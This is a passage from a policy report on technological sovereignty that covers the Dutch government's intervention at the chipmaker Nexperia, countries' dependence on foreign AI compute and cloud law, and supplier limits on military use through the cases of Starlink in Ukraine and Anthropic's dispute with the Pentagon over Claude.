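On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order against Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. No minister had used the Act since it came into force in 1952. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it allows ministers to give orders to companies if they think it necessary. Under the order, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for up to a year without the minister's agreement.

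Karremans gave his reasons in a letter to parliament of 14 October, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He accused Zhang of improperly moving production capacity, money and patent rights to a foreign company that Zhang owned. In a second letter of 19 November, also titled *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he added that there had been plans to close or run down the European factories and research sites once the transfer was far enough along. Without the order, he wrote, wafer production would soon have disappeared from Europe. He wanted to keep it there because he thought supplies were safer when Europe needed the Chinese packaging plants and those plants needed European wafers.

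People commonly call the order a seizure, but Karremans rejected that description. The order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions but gave him no power to run the company, a distinction this report drew earlier for AI models. Nexperia's managers continued to run its factories.

How much American pressure influenced the order is less clear. Karremans told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any country. According to Tan, however, court documents record Dutch officials telling Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) also says that the Netherlands had been working to secure such an exemption. Both accounts can be true, since Washington did not need to give instructions if its rule had already made Zhang's presence ruinous for the company.

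### Fifty days

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Karremans issues the order without announcing it |
| 1 October | Several Nexperia directors ask the Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, for an inquiry |
| 4 October | China requires export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants |
| 7 October | The Enterprise Chamber suspends Zhang |
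| 12 October | The order becomes public |
| 26 October | Nexperia's head office stops sending wafers to its plant in China |
| 1 November | The United States and China announce that exports will resume |
| 19 November | Karremans suspends the order |

The Enterprise Chamber went further than the minister had. Besides suspending Zhang, it appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. It acted on a petition from Nexperia's directors, although the Dutch state joined the case to explain its order. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal says in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, its summary of a later ruling, that the minister's order played no part in its decision.

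China's export measure stopped most of the company's finished chips from reaching foreign customers. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, sees it as part of a wider shift in Beijing's approach from the contest over advanced technology to cheap components that every industry needs. Volkswagen puts about 2,000 Nexperia chips in each car, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, and in late October it had enough for about another week. Volvo also warned of factory closures. In early November some carmakers had only a few days' supply left, and Karremans confirmed in his second letter that production had stopped at some companies.

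Exports restarted under an agreement between Washington and Beijing. As part of a wider trade truce, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China began to grant exemptions for Nexperia chips. Karremans then suspended his order, calling the suspension a constructive step in response to China's goodwill. He kept only the requirement that Nexperia inform him when it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. The court's measures stayed in force, and he cited them as one reason he could suspend the order.

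The shortage continued because Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations had stopped working together. On 28 November Nexperia was still warning of imminent stoppages at its customers. Tan reports that European carmakers did not find a way round the shortage until January 2026.

### Why the Chinese plants did not obey

Nexperia's head office owned the Chinese subsidiaries, and an owner can normally replace a subsidiary's managers. But the plants, staff and managers were all in China, and the managers sided with Wingtech. In October a letter told Chinese employees to ignore instructions from the Netherlands. CEPA, an American think tank, says the Chinese subsidiary sent it, Techzine's sources say Wingtech did, and Tan says the Chinese government did. Whoever sent it, an employee in Dongguan who followed Dutch orders risked trouble with a local boss and perhaps with the state, while the Dutch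 court could do very little to an employee who ignored them. The subsidiary soon resumed sales inside China and required its distributors to pay in yuan.

The head office could no longer inspect the plants properly either. It warned customers that chips made in China after 13 October might not be authentic or meet its standards.

Nexperia's Dutch head office put pressure on the Chinese unit mainly by cutting off its wafers, on the grounds that the Chinese managers had broken the terms of payment. The Chinese unit called this "extremely irresponsible". Unlike the American machines that TSMC stood to lose in 2020, the wafers for Nexperia's simple chips were replaceable, though replacing them took the Chinese unit longer than it had suggested. In December 2025 it told customers that it had enough Chinese wafers for the whole of 2026. But its chief told Yicai in September 2026 that trial production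 on new, larger wafers had begun only in July and August and that the Dongguan plant was still recovering. *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (Digitimes, 2026) reports that by then the unit also said it had complete Chinese supply chains for two product lines.

The Netherlands clearly had authority over the parent company, but China has the same right to regulate factories on its territory, including by requiring export licences. The dispute was therefore partly a clash between two legal authorities, and where they clashed, the state where the factory was located prevailed. The Netherlands kept the Hamburg and Manchester plants under the head office's direction with the cooperation of managers there and without opposition from the German or British government. In Dongguan, the managers did not cooperate and the Chinese government opposed the head office's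 control.

### Objections from Wingtech and Beijing

Wingtech called the order a disproportionate "deprivation of property" with no legal basis, and in January 2026 it was seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands in arbitration under the China-Netherlands investment treaty. Its lawyers described Zhang as a successful businessman steering the company through geopolitical trouble and said the government's move had blindsided Wingtech, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the intervention "improper administrative interference" and told the Netherlands to correct its mistake.

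The Dutch government replied that the order concerned governance failures at one company and was not aimed at any country, and that ministers could not interfere with an independent court. In its update of 19 November, the government responded to China's claim that the order was unlawful by describing the talks with Beijing and the court's independence, but it gave no legal argument. Karremans also criticised China's export measure because he believed governments should use export controls only to stop the spread of dangerous goods.

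On expropriation, the court replies that the shares still belong to Yuching Holding, the subsidiary through which Wingtech owns them. Yuching has lost only its majority of votes, and only while the proceedings last. It kept control of one share so that it could attend meetings and receive information. That is a fair answer in law, but the difference between losing the votes and losing the shares must look small to Wingtech, which has been unable to appoint a director or set a budget at Nexperia for more than a year. Nexperia, in turn, cannot direct the plants it owns in China.

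The court has so far found only reasons to doubt Zhang's conduct. It ordered an investigation on 11 February 2026, after finding that Nexperia had mishandled a conflict of interest involving WingSkySemi, a chipmaker that Zhang founded in 2020. Techzine, citing court documents, reports that he pushed Nexperia to order $200 million of wafers from WingSkySemi when Nexperia needed $70 to $80 million worth. The court also saw indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy without consulting colleagues, restricted the powers of European managers and stopped keeping to agreements with the ministry.

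### Rival courts in 2026

In 2026 each side sued in the courts where it was strongest. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that in August the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. On 2 November a court in The Hague ruled that Nexperia's Chinese unit could not use a Chinese judgment inside the EU to limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights. Nexperia has also sued Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

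On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The fines may still matter to Wingtech, because Nexperia is its most valuable asset within reach of a Dutch court.

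The same ruling let the court's appointees ask outside investors about buying a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the appointees have proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority share of the rest, and calls this expropriation. The appointees say they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake or trying to divide the company. They also say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in countries where the chipmaker does business. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the two halves could still reunite and that Wingtech should get compensation if they did not, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

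### Did the order achieve its aims?

Karremans wanted to keep Nexperia's factories and knowledge in Europe, and to a large extent they have stayed. The European plants are working and the Dutch company is still the registered owner of the group's patents. Dutch press reports support his claim that these were at risk. Unnamed sources told the newspaper NRC that Zhang meant to dismiss 40% of the European staff and that Wingtech had been preparing since mid-September to move about 500 patent families to China. The Brussels think tank Bruegel argues that the American rule change had removed any benefit to Wingtech of having Nexperia in Europe, which would have given Zhang a motive.

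The court probably deserves more credit than the minister, Karremans. His order lasted 50 days, while Zhang has been suspended since October 2025. A Volt member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, asked whether the order would have been enough without the court's decision. The order could have blocked a transfer of patents, but Zhang would have remained in charge and Karremans would have had to catch each harmful decision as it came. The order may have mattered most in its first week, before the court suspended Zhang. Karremans told parliament that the only realistic alternative was nationalisation, but accepted that he could have handled parts of the affair better.

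The order failed to protect supplies. It was meant to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), but most of them became unavailable within days. ECFR's *When the chips are down* warned early on that the intervention could cause the result it was meant to prevent. China imposed its export measure three days before the court suspended Zhang, so the suspension cannot have triggered it. The likely triggers were the Dutch order and the American rule, which are difficult to separate because they came about a day apart.

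Nexperia has since recovered without its Chinese plants, though as a smaller company. Its revenue was $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about three-quarters of the whole group's in 2024. It has expanded packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines and signed up India's Tata Electronics to make and package chips. Nexperia reported $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, mostly from the loss of its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

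The mutual dependence that Karremans hoped to preserve is mostly gone. European customers are less exposed to a Chinese export ban than they were in 2025, but the Chinese plants are also becoming less dependent on European wafers. If Beijing blocked exports from Dongguan again, the Netherlands would have less to withhold in return.

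## Recognised states that depend on foreign computing

Most members of the United Nations have no company comparable to TSMC or ASML. Their governments have an undisputed right to make law at home, but the AI that their ministries and companies use runs on foreign chips, often in data centres that foreign companies operate and sometimes in another country.

### Where the compute is and who runs it

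Governments that want "compute sovereignty" may be concerned with how much AI compute is on their territory, which countries' companies own it, or which countries' companies supply the chips. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) studied all three by checking the customer websites of nine large cloud companies, which together have about 70% of the world market. Each company divides its service into regions, which are clusters of linked data centres near a named city, and lists the chips customers can rent in each.

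Of 225 cloud regions, 132 offered AI chips, spread across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Customers could train models in 24 of those countries, while the other nine had only chips suited to running trained models. Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in these clouds, and South Africa the only African one. European companies ran six of the 132 regions, according to figures in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

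A census like this shows whether a chip is on offer but not how many are available, which cloud companies keep secret. In an earlier count, from 2023, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) found more regions with AI chips in China (27) than in the United States (22). But eight of the nine regions with Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training, were in the United States, and none was in China.

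Epoch AI, a research group, added up the performance of individual clusters instead. That comes closer to measuring capacity, but its database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Epoch also used companies' chip purchases to estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information, up to the third quarter of 2024, on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They recorded who would operate each project and used the money invested as a rough proxy for computing capacity.

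| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud regions on its territory (Hawkins and colleagues) | 26 of 132 | 22 of 132 |
| AI cloud regions that its companies run (Hawkins and colleagues) | 87 of 132 | 39 of 132 |
| Performance of AI clusters on its territory, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 75% | 15% |
| Value of data centre projects outside the US that its companies run (Richardson and colleagues) | 48% | 5% |

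Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil. The United States then has a legal claim, either as the host or as the operator's home country, over

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76,

or about 76% of the total. This figure could be well off in either direction. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and the sum treats all of that as non-American. If American companies ran the same share of it as they did of the rest, about 75%, the total would be nearly 90%. Gaps in the public data on Chinese projects would pull it the other way.

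A legal claim over a data centre does not by itself give a state control of it. The host country, the operator's home country and the users' country can all claim authority over the same machines, as the Netherlands and China did over Nexperia's plants.

Many governments have responded by paying for AI of their own. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted 185 such projects by June 2026. More than three-fifths had a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company. Nvidia supplied the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% in a few months, but these projects may still buy American chips.

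### What a seat at the United Nations gives

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. The resolution scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

Every member state can speak in the dialogue and has an equal vote on who joins the panel, even if it has no AI data centres. In February 2026 the United States, which has most of the world's AI data centres, opposed the panel as an overreach and lost the vote by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side.

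Neither body has any power over a company or a state. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report that must not prescribe policy, and its members serve as individuals, not as national delegates. The dialogue's co-chairs produce a summary. Neither body covers military AI. A small country's government may learn a good deal from the panel about what researchers know, but the panel cannot make a company hand over a model for testing. A seat therefore helps a government a little with inspecting a model, but does not help it run, change or stop one.

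Small states can gain more from their standing by acting together. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* cites an AI guide that Singapore and Rwanda developed for the Forum of Small States, partly to help its 108 member countries combine their demand and talent.

### How far the comparison with weak African states holds

Jackson and Rosberg's main observation, that recognition does not depend on capacity, readily applies to states that rely on foreign computing. No state has lost its seat or its right to make law because it lacks data centres. The rest of their argument applies less well to these states.

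The weak states they described could not enforce laws on their own territory. Norway and Canada can, and if a company in either country defies a court, the police can go to its data centre. They are not weak states in that sense, but they lack control over a technology whose essential parts come from elsewhere. Some countries can neither enforce their laws nor control the technology.

Recognition also protected African governments from losing territory. No comparable rule protects a country from losing its cloud services. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. If a state may generally stop trading with another, it can presumably stop its companies from selling computing there, unless a treaty forbids it.

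The African rule also rested on mutual fear, whereas dependence on computing is one-sided. Kenya would suffer badly if Amazon and Microsoft withdrew, but it has no comparable service to withhold from the United States. A closer parallel is Mobutu's appeal for foreign troops. A recognised government can invite foreign cloud companies in and give them land, permits and electricity, and it may come to depend on them for services it could not provide itself.

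### How the CLOUD Act reaches data abroad

The United States can obtain data stored in other countries through the companies that hold it. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft refused to hand over those it kept in Dublin, arguing that the warrant had no force outside the United States, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data covered by a warrant wherever it is stored.

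Under the Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps them. Investigators still need a warrant for the content of emails and files, but can get some other records with a subpoena or a lesser court order. They serve the order on the company, which retrieves the data from its foreign servers. The government of the country hosting the servers does not have to agree or even know.

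The company can ask an American court to cancel the order. The CLOUD Act provides a specific ground for this if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the European Union does not. Under the EU's data protection law, a foreign court order is not sufficient reason to transfer personal data, so a cloud company can face contradictory legal duties.

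In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. The US CLOUD Act does not require companies to decrypt data, so customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the only key. Encryption offers less protection when an AI model processes the data, because the model normally needs it in readable form.

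The CLOUD Act gives the United States no power to stop a service. For that it has sanctions and export controls.

### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court sits in The Hague under a treaty that the United States has not joined. In February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan. The sanctions barred Americans and American companies from providing him with services. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

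Many Europeans took this to mean that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft denied it, saying that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The two versions mostly agree, in that Khan lost his account and the court kept its service, but it is unclear from either whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disconnected him.

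Microsoft later told the New York Times that it had changed its policy, and that it had left four judges' accounts active when the United States sanctioned them in June. The company evidently had some discretion, but this is only partly reassuring, because the judges' access to their email depended on how a company in Washington state interpreted American law.

The Netherlands, as host of the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a duty to protect the court's work, but it had no practical way to restore the email account of the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan. Microsoft had promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but if it lost, it would presumably have to obey. By October the ICC had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source package.

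### Three policies in Krasner's terms

*Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) uses Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty to explain why governments do nearly opposite things in the name of AI sovereignty. Huynh leaves out international legal sovereignty and compares policies by the other three.

The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the work is. In effect, it would exclude foreign providers from the most sensitive work and, for the rest, mainly require companies to keep the data in Europe. Huynh argues that this would strengthen Westphalian sovereignty by putting sensitive data beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act and a Chinese law that obliges companies to help the intelligence services. It would also raise costs and, for a time, make services less capable.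 Interdependence sovereignty would stay weak because most businesses would keep using the same American clouds.

This seems right about ownership, though a European provider with a large American business may also be subject to American jurisdiction. It also suggests that the requirements for less sensitive work would give little protection against foreign governments, since Microsoft's servers in Dublin were already in Europe. A wholly European cloud would still need American chips, so the United States could still limit its growth.

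Malaysia hosts both Amazon's and Alibaba's data centres. Huynh argues that this strengthens its interdependence sovereignty, because it has another supplier if either superpower threatens to cut it off, but weakens its Westphalian sovereignty, because both American and Chinese law can reach data stored on Malaysian soil. The first claim is doubtful, because interdependence sovereignty is the ability to regulate what crosses a state's borders, and a second supplier does not help Malaysia do that. A second supplier does make it harder for one foreign power to dictate to Malaysia, which is closer to the meaning of Westphalian sovereignty, so on that reading the policy both strengthens and weakens Westphalian sovereignty.

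The Chinese option may also be less useful than it looks. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later, after a White House adviser drew attention to them. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, a measure the United States wanted in order to stop smuggling to China. Malaysia used its own authority much as Washington wished, as the Netherlands did with its licences for ASML.

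India's rules of February 2026 require labels and identifying data on AI-generated media. Large platforms must remove illegal content within hours and use automated tools to detect AI-generated media and unlawful material, including child sexual abuse material. In July the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements in India that led users to such material. The government ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content within a day of the report and gave it a week to explain. Huynh treats this as a case of legal authority without control, because private companies build and run the systems that would have to carry out the law.

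The Indian government was not inspecting Instagram's mandatory advertising checks itself, and learned from a broadcaster that they had failed. The same could easily happen to the American government, which does not run Instagram's advertising checks either. The advertisements alone do not show that India cannot make Meta obey, because every country has crimes that its police miss. India is one of Meta's largest markets, so its orders have some force. A small country would have the same difficulty with inspection and much less power to punish Meta afterwards.

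### The comparison with oil

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares the companies that sell governments "sovereign AI" with the Western companies that ran Middle Eastern oil for much of the twentieth century. The oil companies held concessions, which gave them exclusive rights over large areas in return for payments to the government. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, calculated Iran's royalties with complicated formulas, which kept negotiations focused on how to divide the money rather than on who should control the oil. Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in modernisation. Nvidia now uses similar language with governments that provide land and electricity for its "AI factories".

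Iran's nationalisation of its oil industry in 1951 went badly at first. The British organised a boycott, exports almost stopped, and in 1953 the United States and Britain helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Producers did much better in the 1970s, when several nationalised their oil and Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco in stages. They gained ownership, a far larger share of the profits and the power to decide how much to produce. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had acquired formal authority, but they still needed information about what the companies were doing. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* quotes a warning that governments unable to scrutinise operations might never have "more than token authority over the oil companies".

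The comparison fails at an important point, as the paper acknowledges. Oil companies came to extract a resource the country already had, so a government that expelled them kept the oil. AI companies offer to bring technology in. If a government seized a foreign company's data centre, the chips would go out of date within a few years, and the operator could withhold software updates and its best models. The threat of nationalisation is therefore much weaker for AI. However, the paper argues that AI companies also take resources out, including data, and recommends that governments trace those data and measure how much technology they receive in return.

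Lehdonvirta has made a different comparison with oil. According to ITPro, he told the New York Times that countries that produce compute could gain the kind of influence oil producers have had. Here the United States resembles Saudi Arabia and most other countries resemble oil importers, which fits the measurements better. After the 1973 oil shock, few importers became self-sufficient, but many built up emergency reserves and looked for other suppliers.

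### Self-sufficiency or managed interdependence

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recommends much the same for AI, under the name "managed interdependence". A government would list its dependencies layer by layer, from minerals and energy to chips and models. It would then address those it can change, buy from several suppliers and insist on technical standards that let it switch between them.

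Tanner and colleagues' best argument is that almost no country can be fully self-sufficient. They class China as a leader in every layer, yet it still cannot buy an EUV machine or make one that matches ASML's. The United States depends on TSMC and ASML. A smaller country that waited for domestic substitutes would spend a great deal on worse AI, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that countries that fail to adopt AI also risk losing some of their sovereignty. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, which published the report by Tanner and colleagues, disclose donations from several large technology companies that would lose business if governments chose self-sufficiency, but the point about chokepoints still holds.

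The case for self-sufficiency starts from those chokepoints. A foreign government that controls one indispensable layer can stop everything that depends on it, so a country that replaces only some layers may gain little. CNAS makes this point about national data centres, which reduce dependence on American clouds but not on American chips. Buying from several suppliers does not help if they all rely on the same chipmaker, and common standards are useful only while someone else is willing to sell. Foreign customers had no say when an American order took two Claude models offline in June 2026.

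That is a strong reason to want self-sufficiency, but it doesn't make self-sufficiency easier to achieve. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a compromise in which countries pool just enough compute to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible. Without any fallback, it argues, those who control the compute may ignore a government's rules when they matter most. This approach is probably the best version of managed interdependence, because it doesn't rely on suppliers' goodwill. Installed chips keep working after an embargo begins, so a modest reserve of them and a model whose weights the government holds could keep essential services going for some years, though not at the frontier.

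The government would also need to be able to move its services to the reserve. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what leaving a cloud provider requires: rewriting applications, transferring large amounts of data, replacing login and monitoring systems, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff. A state with full jurisdiction over a public service can still be unable to do all this without interrupting the service. The International Criminal Court has chosen to switch providers, but only for office software, which is much easier to replace than a frontier model.

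## Suppliers' limits on military use: Starlink in Ukraine and Claude at the Pentagon

The International Criminal Court had time to look for another software supplier, but an army that comes to rely on a private product during a war usually does not. The supplier may also have its own views on how the army should use the product. Ukraine faced this problem in 2022 with Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and the United States faced it in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. The United States had and used a great deal of legal power over Anthropic, while Ukraine had almost none over SpaceX.

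### Ukraine's dependence on Starlink

About an hour before Russia's invasion on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers knocked out the modems of Viasat, an American satellite company whose customers included the Ukrainian army. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, for Starlink terminals. Musk turned on the service within hours.

A terminal is a small dish that connects to whichever of SpaceX's thousands of satellites is passing overhead. SpaceX divides the ground into cells and uses software to control which cells get a signal and which terminals may use it. Staff at the company's offices in the United States can therefore cut off a region or a single dish.

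Ukrainian troops came to use tens of thousands of Starlink terminals to watch live video from drones, direct artillery and link command posts. No other network could have replaced Starlink quickly. Its nearest rival, Eutelsat's OneWeb, had about 650 satellites, and its terminals were much more expensive. When Starlink failed worldwide for two and a half hours in July 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the whole front.

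Ukraine's government had an undisputed right to defend its territory, which most other governments consider to include Crimea. But that right gave it no authority over SpaceX, a company in the United States. Under SpaceX's terms of service, Starlink was not meant for use with weapons.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

In *Elon Musk* (2023), the biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast. Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because SpaceX would then have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson accepted the correction and said that the Ukrainians had only thought they had coverage.

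Musk later gave a different reason. He said that American sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from offering service there without the US government's approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn it on but never received one. If so, the government had legal authority over coverage in Crimea and did not use it. In every account, Musk made the decision and Ukraine could not overrule him. Still, declining to extend a service is less serious than withdrawing it from troops who are using it.

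In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was counter-attacking. At least a hundred terminals went offline, drones lost their connections, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong.

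SpaceX did not provide service in Russian-held areas, so at least some of the outages that Ukrainian soldiers described that autumn could have happened because units advanced quickly beyond the covered zone before anyone redrew it. But this doesn't fit the Reuters account, in which an order cut off terminals that had been working. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November anyway, so if Musk gave the order, it delayed the campaign but did not change its outcome.

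### The Pentagon's contract and Ukraine's whitelist

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. According to the New York Times, the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon, rather than Musk, decide where in Ukraine they worked. This protected service on those terminals if SpaceX changed its mind, but the American government could still restrict it. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk said the report was false.

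Russian troops were also using Starlink, with terminals that middlemen had bought abroad, and by January 2026 they were fitting these terminals to attack drones. Fedorov, by then the defence minister, asked SpaceX for help. The company first blocked terminals moving at high speed, then in early February began to serve only terminals on a list that the Ukrainian government keeps. Civilians register their terminals at public service centres or online, and army units use a separate military channel. Russian units lost their connections along much of the front, as did some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered.

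The list let Ukraine's government decide who may use the network on its territory, which it could not do in 2022. It still depends on SpaceX to carry out each decision, and SpaceX could stop doing so or stop the service altogether.

### Two restrictions on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov through other contractors' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By then it had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work. Press reports in early 2026 described Claude as the only frontier model on the military's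 classified networks.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude would select and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. An agency can legally buy or collect many scattered facts about people, and a model can assemble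 them into detailed profiles of everyone at once.

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling Claude a danger to the military with treating it as indispensable.

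Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March his under secretary Emil Michael, who had written the risk assessment, sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

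### Why there were two statutes and two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which give the government similar powers but send challenges to different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence act that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
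| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same acts, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where a company can challenge it | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

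Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, in San Francisco and Washington. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. After the two rulings, civilian agencies could use Claude, but contractors could not use it on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

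### The California ruling

In her final ruling of 27 August, Lin sided almost entirely with Anthropic. Relying largely on the government's own words, she held that it had violated the company's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in a memo that the dispute had grown from a "potentially manageable" negotiation into an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic was becoming more hostile in the press.

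The government replied that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused the contract term without commenting publicly. Lin found this implausible because the same restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and raised Anthropic's security clearance, and the private talks had stayed polite. She also pointed to Michael's email and to the government's continuing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity capabilities.

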